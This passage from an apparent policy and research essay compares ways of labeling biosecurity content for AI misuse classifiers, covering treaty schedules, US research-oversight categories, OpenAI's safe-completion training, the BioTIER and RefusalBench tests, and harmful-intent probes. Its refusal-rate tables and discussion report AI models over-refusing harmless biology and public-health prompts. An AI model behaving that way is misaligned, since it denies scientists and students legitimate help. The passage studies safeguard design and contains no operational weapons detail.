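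That last number is probably due to the classifier misapplying the treaty's fairly precise definition, not to the definition itself, since most graduate-level chemistry isn't about acquiring or producing Schedule 1 chemicals. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors came from a limited understanding of chemistry. These results are from early 2025, and a current classifier might do much better.

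The team also found that a classifier worked best when they built it from a model with no earlier safety training. They suspect that safety training teaches a model a different definition of harm, such as one that includes all discussion of explosives, and that this interferes with the written definition. A company can adopt a public definition and still end up with a filter that partly follows a different definition.

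Biology is harder for two reasons. First, a chemical's identity determines whether it is on a schedule, whereas most of the biological categories concern the outcome of an experiment, which takes judgment. Second, the closest biological equivalents to the schedules are the Select Agent and Australia Group lists, which the 2026 policy leaves in force but doesn't use in its definition.

The second reason is probably more serious. The chemistry rules cover someone who wants to obtain and use an existing weapon. The seven DGOF outcomes mostly describe making an agent more dangerous or bringing back one that no longer exists. A person who wanted to acquire and grow a dangerous pathogen that already occurs in nature might not need to produce any of these outcomes. Research overseers can leave that problem to the Select Agent regulations and criminal law, but a filter that took its labels only from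 the seven outcomes would miss an obvious kind of misuse.

### Policy categories as a scoring rubric

Researchers have also begun to apply the biological categories to text. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from the Fink report in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of AI models on biosecurity risk assessment. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used the 2024 US categories to look for dual-use content in biology preprints, which are papers that scientists share before a journal has reviewed them. (The lead author is not the Sharma of the Anthropic paper.)

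The team collected 52,713 English-language preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main server for biology. They used only titles and abstracts, and worked in three steps:

1. They searched for agent names, technical protocols and policy terms from the 2024 US policy and the Australia Group's control list. This left 2,361 papers (4.5%), of which they took the 1,000 most recent.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC and three covered PEPPs. The team wrote the other five, which it called governance criteria, to capture technical detail such as production methods.
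3. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

The team flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers: 114 on at least one DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion, with some overlap. If the 1,000 papers are typical of the 2,361, and the keyword search missed nothing important, the team would have flagged about 1% of all the preprints.

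These papers did not necessarily meet the policy's definitions, because a single high score was enough to flag a paper, while the definitions required both an agent and an outcome. One PEPP criterion covered any research involving a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely, so a study of an ordinary circulating virus could qualify. The criteria also differed from the policy's outcomes by separating host range from tissue tropism, which the policies list together, and by restoring the weaponization item from the Fink report. The scoring scale measured how explicit the evidence was and did not separately measure how serious the consequences would be.

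One flagged paper studied how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people. Sharma, Singh and colleagues call this a legitimate public health goal, and stress that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous or its authors careless. The flag seems reasonable as a description of the paper's subject, but it would be a weak reason to block a conversation about the paper.

The team then measured consistency using Krippendorff's alpha and repeated the scoring with GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. The averages below are simple means of the published values.

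| Criteria | Papers flagged by GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1: average alpha (range) | GPT-OSS-120B: average alpha (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine DURC | 114 | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.62 (0.25 to 0.83) |
| Three PEPP | 142 | 0.68 (0.55 to 0.78) | 0.69 (0.50 to 0.84) |
| Five governance | 53 | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.31 to 0.65) |

Both models scored the policy-based criteria more steadily than the ones the team invented. This is some evidence for taking labels from policy, and it would make sense if the policy terms were common in the models' training data. But the team's governance criteria depend on technical details that abstracts rarely contain, so they may have been harder to score.

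Even the better averages are only around 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. By the published values, GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on seven criteria, or eight if 0.668 counts, and never quite reached 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.67 on five, although the paper's summary gives the number as ten.

These alphas are also a narrower measure than agreement between experts, because they show only how consistently one model scores the same paper on different runs. A model could be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and the study had no large-scale human check on accuracy. In its control groups, 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded averaged 0.020, and 500 papers from a server that carries mostly other sciences averaged 0.001. So the method can tell pathogen research from unrelated work, but it is still unknown whether it can tell worrying pathogen research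 from the ordinary kind.

On the keyword-selected papers, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 1.162 across the 17 criteria, about six times GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.19. If that gap is real, two companies using the same public categories, rubric and threshold could flag very different amounts of text because they used different judge models. However, the paper describes most of GPT-4.1's scores as zero, with few reaching 1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.162. The two averages may have been calculated differently, in which case the real gap could be smaller.

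The names of the criteria are also inconsistent. In the chart of scores and the instructions to the model, the fourth DURC criterion is altered host range and the sixth is altered tissue tropism. In the table of alphas, the fourth is enhanced transmissibility and the sixth is immune evasion, and several others also differ. A reader therefore can't tell which category an individual alpha belongs to, although the averages for the three groups should still be meaningful. This sort of mistake is easier to find when the labels come from a published standard, though it can still happen.

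### A project is not a message

The most basic objection to borrowing labels from policy categories is that the policy is applied to whole projects, while a filter has to classify individual messages. Under the 2024 rules, researchers declared potential Category 1 work in the proposal and the funding agency decided whether it qualified, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*.

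A student who asks a chatbot why most bird flu viruses rarely infect people is asking about host range, but there is no experiment and so no outcome to expect. Questions about a real project may be spread over weeks of conversation, and any one message may show very little of the project.

One reply is that these policies have always been partly about information. The 2012 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* aimed to reduce the misuse of knowledge as well as products. Pannu and colleagues point out that experts have already used recommendations on dual-use research to judge what information scientists should share publicly.

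In the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government advises journals to consider setting up review procedures for manuscripts that describe potential DGOF research. Such reviews would apply the policy's categories to text. An editor's task is much more like a classifier's than a funding committee's is, because the editor mainly judges a document.

Still, a manuscript describes a whole experiment, usually with its methods and results, and the editor can ask the authors questions. A long, detailed answer from a chatbot may contain enough to compare with a policy category, but a one-line question usually won't. The categories are therefore probably more useful for labeling answers than requests.

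### Benefits and funding

Policy reviewers also weigh the benefits of research, which a classifier can't easily do. For instance, the U.S. Government allows a faster review when research is needed to respond to a declared public health emergency and its potential benefits exceed its risks. A classifier given only a question about the same experiment can't determine whether there is an emergency or whether the user is working on it.

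A company can do some of this weighing in advance. The harmless list in the Anthropic paper is in effect a set of decisions that certain topics are worth allowing, whoever asks. This is cruder than judging each project, but it resembles the 2024 policy's examples of work that typically fell outside Category 2. The 2026 definition includes some of this weighing, so a company that borrowed only its seven outcomes would have to judge the benefits itself.

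Another objection is that these policies are funding rules. The 2026 policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, and left a working group to explore further action on privately funded research. Most chatbot users have no federal grant, and many live outside the United States. Sharma, Singh and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with formal DURC oversight.

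A funding rule's scope determines who has to comply, but it is little help in judging what is dangerous. An experiment that makes a virus more transmissible carries the same biological risk whether a government or a private foundation pays for it. A company can therefore use the policy's description of the experiment as a label and ignore the rules about grants.

That seems right about the risk, but it weakens the argument from accountability. The US government is accountable for its decisions about federal money, but it has not agreed to answer for a chatbot's refusal to help a student in Brazil, and a company would be misleading people if it suggested otherwise. *HaloGuard 1.0* raises the related concern that existing training datasets often reflect their creators' labeling policies, which may differ from the policy of the system that uses them.

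### When the policy changes

Labels also go out of date. The U.S. Government replaced the Category 1 and Category 2 definitions a little over two years after issuing them, and about two months after Sharma, Singh and colleagues published the study that relied on them.

A change in policy can make an old label wrong even when the text and the biology stay the same. For example, the 2026 definition no longer exempts tuberculosis bacteria, so a classifier trained on labels from the 2024 policy would need new examples to follow it.

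Two facts make policy revisions less of a problem. The list of outcomes has barely changed since 2012, so a label such as "altered host range" would have stayed valid through every revision, unlike "Category 1". Updating a classifier is also fairly simple if its training data is generated from written rules. Sharma and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, in which the team can edit the rules, called a constitution, and generate new examples from them. The company would still have to retrain and retest the classifier, and results from before and after the change would be hard to compare.

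A company's private definition can change too, possibly more often and without public notice. But official definitions sometimes change for political reasons, and a company may think a revision is a mistake. If it adopts only the revisions it likes, it is effectively writing its own definition again. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a review of the policies up to 2024, found ambiguities and shortcomings as well as shared features, so even a company trying to follow every revision would have to interpret parts of the policies itself.

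### Tags and blocking decisions

The main reply to these objections is that a company can use policy categories as descriptive tags and decide separately what to block. A tag would record that an answer concerns, say, drug resistance in a pathogen, and a different rule would determine whether the user sees it.

Research oversight already somewhat separates the category from the response, since the same seven outcomes can lead to review or to prohibition, depending on the project. Existing filters can also separate them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a model that returns a category along with its verdict, and notes that a system can use a guard model's output to allow, block, log, route or escalate a request. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) attaches metadata to its test prompts to support access policies that differ between users. Sharma, Singh and colleagues suggest that biosafety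 committees use automated scores to choose which submissions experts should read first, and that authors could declare dual-use content by ticking boxes on a preprint server. They don't propose that servers reject flagged papers.

Separating the decision to tag a request from the decision to block it resolves much of the trouble over benefits and funding, because tagging doesn't require judging either. It also makes a broad category less harmful, since the student's question about bird flu and a detailed plan to alter a virus could both get the host range tag, but only the plan would be blocked.

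But the tag doesn't distinguish the plan from the question, so the company would need its own rule for that, based perhaps on how much detail the answer contains or what the user seems to want. Only the system's vocabulary would then be public and accountable, while the company would make the decision that users care about most. A shared vocabulary would still be useful, because if several companies used the same tags, outsiders could ask each of them what share of host range questions it blocks and compare the answers.

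A company would also have to add tags beyond the seven outcomes to cover people who want to obtain or produce a pathogen that already exists. Sharma, Singh and colleagues did this with criteria on production methods and acquisition routes, but those two criteria were among the least consistent in the study, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.33 for GPT-4.1.

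## The case for labels based on what an answer contains

A company that tags answers with policy categories still needs a rule for which tagged answers to block. It could base the rule on how much usable information an answer discloses. An explanation of why most bird flu viruses rarely infect people would then get a different label from a workable laboratory plan to change that, regardless of who asked.

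One reason to label answers by what they contain is that a person who misuses a chatbot's answer acts on the instructions in it, and those instructions work equally well whatever reason the person gave for wanting them. Another is that the company can log the full text of an answer, so a second reviewer can read exactly what the classifier read. The log contains nothing about the user's plans except what the user chose to type.

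### One request in two wordings

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) show that when a model judges by apparent intent instead, it can answer one request and refuse another for the same information. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to decide from the user's prompt whether to comply fully or refuse outright. The team gave o3 two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that a person asking such a question might be preparing a holiday fireworks display, doing a school project or building explosives.

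Yuan and colleagues call this kind of training brittle because it teaches a model when to refuse but much less about what makes an answer unsafe. In biology, it also leaves policy writers with two bad options. They can have the model refuse all virology questions, or allow the questions and accept that some complete answers will be dangerous.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in computer security. Three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the opening remarks were different. Both teams chose their examples to make a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often wording changes the outcome. But they show that two requests for the same information can get different labels when the labels are based on apparent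 intent.

### Training a model to give a safe answer

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, teaches a model to give the most helpful answer it can within the company's safety policy. In the first stage, the model learns from examples written by a model that had the relevant policy in front of it. Each example uses one of three responses:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
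- **Safe completion:** the model gives high-level guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, because even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each one:

*r* = *h* × *s*

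Here *s* is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and *h* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation.

In a hypothetical example, a complete dangerous protocol scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it to the other two. But an answer that breaks the policy slightly could score *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. The formula rules out severe violations, but it can favor a mild one if the answer is helpful enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how harshly the grader scores borderline answers.

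OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit this method. The test used to be whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer gives "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but may not give targeted help with stealing a car.

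OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a similar rule for biology, based on detail. By default, the company wants its models to give the public high-level insights about dual-use topics such as virology and genetic engineering, but to withhold actionable steps and help with troubleshooting laboratory work. This is a drawback for biologists, since a scientist with a failed experiment probably needs the troubleshooting much more than the overview.

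The method still uses intent to some degree. If a user openly states a plan to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. The graders also see the prompt, not just the answer. OpenAI's rule is therefore based on content mainly when intent is unclear, which Yuan and colleagues say is true of most high-risk biology questions.

Safe-completion training changes what the model writes, while a misuse classifier decides whether text gets through. The two need very similar labels because the grader that produces *s* scores how badly a finished answer breaks a policy, much as an output classifier does. But a classifier alone can't turn a dangerous answer into a general one. If a model writes three safe paragraphs and then a dangerous one, the classifier can only cut the answer short or withhold it.

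### How well safe completions worked

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collected four answers to each, and had another model grade the answers.

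In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. The scale makes this gain look more impressive than it is, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition and a refusal with some safety advice gets at least a 2. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

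The biology case study used 620 prompts, including some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other model and scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both measures, and a smaller share of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm (14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3). These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe answer, and the gap between them may partly reflect other differences between the two models.

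One worry about these results is that the automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy, which the models had learned to satisfy. The team therefore asked people who had not seen the policy to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completion vs. refusal training | 90% vs. 87% | 53% vs. 30% |
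| Production: GPT-5 Thinking vs. o3 | 90% vs. 85% | 56% vs. 32% |

The human judgments support the general result, especially on helpfulness. They are weaker evidence about biology, because OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work. Many of them probably couldn't tell which detail in a laboratory protocol makes it usable.

OpenAI has kept the approach. The main measure on difficult safety prompts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy.

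### Breaking usability into parts

"Meaningful facilitation" combines several judgments, and two graders could disagree about any of them. Linder and colleagues separate such judgments for cybersecurity, with a scale for each:

| Scale | What the expert judges | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | 4 |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | 5 |
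| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would show | 4 |
| Defensive benefit | How much it would help someone protect a system | 4 |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | 5 |

When the experts label a request, they assume the model will comply fully and ignore any stated purpose. A company could therefore use the same kind of label before the model writes anything.

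The scales also help distinguish between requests that fall into the same category. Linder and colleagues took two nearly identical requests about different kinds of device. The public catalogs of attack techniques that security specialists use classify both requests in the same way, but the requests were rated differently on the scales for risk, complexity and legitimate use. Biology's policy categories share the catalogs' problem, because two answers tagged "altered host range" could differ greatly in how much they help someone do harm.

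The experts disagreed only slightly about how much a response would contribute to an attack, the scale closest to usability. They sometimes disagreed about the level of expertise involved. Linder and colleagues call the frequency labels "highly subjective" and suggest using data on real requests instead. The frequency scale also slightly reflects purpose, since they treat a rare request as a weak sign of bad intent.

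Each company that uses the framework decides what to refuse, so two companies could agree on every label and still block different requests. One could allow only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit, while the other could use all five scales to write a more permissive rule.

### BioTIER's three sets

*BioTIER*, a set of test prompts from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, applies a similar idea to biology. It sorts prompts by the information they ask for and recommends who should be able to get an answer:

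| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer | Some of the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody; the exception is for vetted researchers who test safeguards | Immune escape, large-scale production |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Verified researchers | Viral reverse genetics, biosafety documentation |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Immunology, close-to-boundary virology |

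Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Marshall and colleagues also recorded each prompt's theme, any biological agent it mentioned, and whether it involved a Select Agent. Language models then scored the prompts for detail, creativity, required skill and practicality, which runs from high-level concepts to directly actionable questions. A company could use these scores to write a finer rule than the three sets provide.

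The name of BioTIER's middle set, "Biomedical DURC", is misleading for anyone who knows the policy. The set includes general laboratory methods, such as ways to engineer viruses or measure how much of a pathogen is present. Biologists use these methods in many projects that would never have met the 2014 policy's three conditions. "Immune escape", which closely resembles one of the policy's seven effects, is in the Catastrophe Avoidance set instead. A company that treated the middle set as the official category would restrict many ordinary methods and might look for actual DURC in the wrong set.

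BioTIER covers the acquisition and production of existing pathogens, which the seven policy outcomes miss. The Catastrophe Avoidance set has themes named "obtaining live virus" and "large-scale production".

The Select Agent tags also show that a list of organisms would reproduce these sets poorly. About 62% of the prompts in the middle set, Biomedical DURC, carry the tag, compared with 33% in the most dangerous set, Catastrophe Avoidance. A filter that looked only for listed agents would therefore flag the less dangerous of the two more often. These shares are weak evidence about real conversations, because the experts chose which agents to write about.

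### How 52 models handled the prompts

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, giving each model every prompt ten times. Three of the models also graded the responses by voting on whether each one contained the substance the prompt had asked for. A response that did counted as an answer, even if it included warnings. The first column of results below covers the Catastrophe Avoidance and Biomedical DURC sets together.

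| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |

The highest and lowest refusal rates differ by about 90 percentage points. GPT-oss 120B did best among models with downloadable weights. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had a refusal rate of only 41.1%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so they are better evidence of how much refusal policies vary than of how current models rank.

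The most cautious models also refused harmless prompts most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts (24%), and its refusals clustered in the ten "close-to-boundary" themes, which contain 60 prompts. If all of its refusals were in those themes, it refused more than half of the prompts there. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such refusals as judgment errors at the edge of risk. Such errors are better than refusing biology in general, but the themes include epidemiology and disease diagnosis and surveillance, so public health workers would run into them often.

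Stricter filtering doesn't always worsen a model's handling of harmless prompts. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of restricted prompts, up from 45.5%, and its handling of harmless prompts had barely changed. The improvement came with a new layer of refusals outside the model. Over roughly the same period, the refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. A BioTIER score therefore describes a system on a particular date, so SecureBio keeps a public tracker.

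Developers also seem to disagree about how usable an answer must be before a model should withhold it. Marshall and colleagues looked for patterns in which prompts each model refused. The main pattern was how often a model refused overall, which explained 61% of the variation. The second explained 10% and was related to how practical the prompts were. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

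Marshall and colleagues left one theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set unnamed for safety. It accounted for over 40% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The researchers call this a blind spot. But developers may disagree with the label because they don't consider the content dangerous, and refusal rates can't show whether they disagreed or missed it.

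Shared categories would at least make such gaps visible. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that companies publish results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.

### The cases a consensus rule leaves out

BioTIER includes only prompts on which its reviewers reached consensus. That makes sense for a test, because a model's score means little if experts can't agree on the right answer. But it also excludes the prompts experts would argue about, which a filter still has to label. A model could get a perfect score on BioTIER and still be erratic on disputed prompts.

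The close-to-boundary themes only partly fill this gap, because they test questions near the line that reviewers agreed were on the safe side. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of risk is currently "a gradient, not a solid line" and that some edge cases may remain. Reporting how many prompts reviewers rejected or rewrote, and why, would help show how wide the disputed area is.

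The harmless prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, although some ask for detailed help with ordinary laboratory methods. A crude filter that blocked anything practical might therefore get a score that overstates how well it separates the two sets by content.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses a design that deals with both problems. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and each group keeps the framing of the task constant while the biological risk changes from benign to borderline to dual-use. If a model answers the benign prompt and refuses the dual-use one, a difference in style can't easily explain the refusal. The model's response to the borderline prompt gives some idea of where it starts to refuse. Labeling a prompt "borderline" is a judgment, but the design includes cases that a test of only clear examples would tend to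 miss.

### No natural cut-off

Labeling by usability is difficult mainly because usability is a matter of degree. An explanation becomes a protocol gradually, as it gains quantities, conditions and solutions to common problems, and nothing in biology marks the point where it becomes dangerous. A scoring scale can describe these degrees of usability, but it doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. Safe-completion training can partly account for degree by penalizing worse violations more heavily, but a filter has to either allow an answer or block it.

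How usable an answer is also depends on the reader. OpenAI wants its answers on dual-use biology to "support expert understanding while withholding sufficient detail to prevent novice misuse". This should work against a novice who needs every step, but an expert with bad intentions may need only the general idea. Linder and colleagues suggest that a future scale could measure the gap between what users can already do and what the model adds, but note that one prompt rarely reveals enough about the user to do so.

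BioTIER counts both correct protocols and confident but wrong ones as answers, although the wrong ones are less usable. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on access to dangerous information rather than a measure of how much a model would help someone. Labeling actual usability would require checking whether a protocol works. Labeling apparent usability is more practical, though it would block some answers that wouldn't have helped anyone.

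A rule applied to each answer separately can also miss harm that builds up across several individually harmless answers. For this reason, Linder and colleagues describe their framework as necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, and has tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence.

The best reply to the problem of degree is to use more than one cut-off. BioTIER has two. The first separates material everyone can see from material only verified researchers can see, and the second separates both from material almost nobody should get. If material is wrongly placed above the first cut-off, verified researchers can still see it, although a student can't. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also tighten restrictions for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, by making GPT-6 Astra's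 refusals stricter and extending them to more dual-use topics.

Tiers make some errors less serious, but they also add a second boundary to argue about, and BioTIER's upper boundary is strict. Immune escape is a normal subject in vaccine research, and current US policy allows potential DGOF research on disrupting immunity to go ahead after review. Under BioTIER's recommendations, a chatbot could still refuse to discuss the details of such an experiment with a scientist who has approval and federal funding for it.

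## The case for labels based on the user's purpose

Under a rule based on purpose, a classifier would allow a scientist's request for help with an approved experiment and still block a request from someone who wanted the same details for an attack. Most people would make the same distinction, and governments already use a rule of this kind to define biological weapons.

### Purpose in weapons law

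The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons without listing any pathogens. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), member countries promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease). They make the same promise about weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". By UNODA's latest count, 189 countries have joined.

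Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, calls the Biological Weapons Convention's test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. A flask of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal at a vaccine company and illegal elsewhere. He notes that the treaty names some activities that qualify as "peaceful purposes" but never defines the term.

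Congress wrote the treaty into US criminal law in 1990, as section 175 of Title 18. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets a penalty of up to life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines that phrase to include possession "for other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Congress added that it did not intend the act to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development".

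In 2001, Congress created a second offense with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes it as broader than the first. It covers anyone who knowingly has an agent whose type or quantity "under the circumstances, is not reasonably justified by" a peaceful purpose. Under that wording, a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone planned an attack. An investigator can examine the type of agent, the amount and the circumstances.

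Purpose matters much less in some neighboring sections of the US Code. Nobody may possess the smallpox virus without the authority of the US health secretary, even for a peaceful experiment, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. Possessing a select agent without the required registration can bring up to five years in prison. So lawmakers kept purpose as the general rule and added lists for the agents that worried them most.

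### Why the drafters avoided lists

The idea of banning chemicals only for certain purposes arose from a failed attempt to ban the chemicals outright. In 1922, after the gas attacks of the First World War, a subcommittee at a conference in Washington considered how to limit chemical weapons. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the negotiations, the subcommittee decided that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas because several had growing peacetime uses. Experts at the League of Nations later developed what lawyers now call the general purpose criterion, which bans certain uses of a substance and leaves the others legal. It first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s.

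*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary committee, gives two reasons why negotiators copied this criterion from the biological treaty into the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so negotiators could ban only some of their applications. A list of substances would also have tied the treaty to the technology of its time and left out weapons not yet invented.

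The chemical treaty's lists, including the schedules that Anthropic's researchers borrowed for their classifier, mainly determine what countries must declare and what international inspectors routinely check. Perry Robinson counted 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals on them. National governments had to enforce the much wider ban based on purpose, which he called "not at all easy or costless to implement".

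The first reason applies well to AI filters, because an explanation of how a virus escapes immunity is as dual-use as any chemical. The second reason is weaker, because the negotiators were choosing between purposes and a list of substances, and a content-based rule doesn't have to be a list. OpenAI's test of "meaningful facilitation" and the seven outcomes in the 2026 US research policy can both cover a pathogen that nobody has discovered yet.

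Mistakes in a treaty also do more harm. A treaty that banned a useful bacterium outright could stop vaccine production around the world, whereas a scientist whose message is blocked can still read the literature or ask a colleague. AI companies can therefore tolerate a cruder rule than treaty negotiators can, as long as it doesn't block too many scientists.

### Two meanings of intent

In this debate, people use "intent" to mean either the scientist's experimental aim, which is what "seeks" refers to in the 2026 DGOF definition, or a wish to do harm. The examples below show how someone can have one without the other.

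| | The experiment aims at one of the seven outcomes | The experiment does not |
|---|---|---|
| **No wish to do harm** | A vaccine team makes a virus that its vaccine doesn't stop, in order to improve the vaccine | A student grows baker's yeast |
| **A wish to do harm** | An attacker makes the same virus in order to release it | An attacker grows a natural pathogen without changing it |

Research policy distinguishes between the columns of this table, and weapons law distinguishes between the rows. The vaccine team needs a review but has committed no crime. The attacker with the natural pathogen has committed a serious crime, even though the experiment has none of the seven outcomes.

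Officials deliberately left intent to harm out of the research categories. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) was defined as legitimate research that someone else might misuse, and scientists were supposed to report their own projects. Far fewer would do so if reporting a project meant admitting that they intended harm.

A company that used DURC or DGOF labels as evidence that a user is malicious would therefore be misreading them. Most people whose questions closely match the categories are probably scientists, because scientists do most of the research they cover. A company that wants to label intent to harm needs a definition from elsewhere, and weapons law is the obvious source.

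### What a "harmful intent" detector detects

Some AI researchers describe their systems as detecting harmful intent, which suggests that classifiers can already do this. A recent example is a probe, a small add-on that uses a language model's internal activity during an exchange to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make such probes less sensitive to isolated technical words, which cause false alarms when biologists and chemists discuss ordinary work.

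The team gave each exchange a single yes-or-no label for "the presence of harmful content". In its synthetic training questions about chemical weapons, a harmful question requested prohibited information, and its harmless counterpart was a legitimate scientific question on a related topic. The team could assign either label without knowing what a real user wanted.

The first of two biology tests combined about 7,000 harmful examples from earlier research on attacks against AI safeguards with 11,000 harmless examples from ordinary chatbot conversations. The second, Bio-Conv, used an in-house collection of biology conversations, some of which broke the policy.

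The overall results look excellent. Attached to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, the probe had an average AUROC of 98.21% across the two tests, up from 97.40% for an earlier probe. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.) He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement over strong earlier probes in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

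The probe did much worse on one of the tests, though. The table below gives its log-space AUROC, which concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, where a real filter would have to operate. A perfect score is 100%.

| Test | Harmless examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and ordinary chats | Everyday conversations | 96.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Bio-Conv | Biology conversations | 68.3% | 66.9% | 74.0% |

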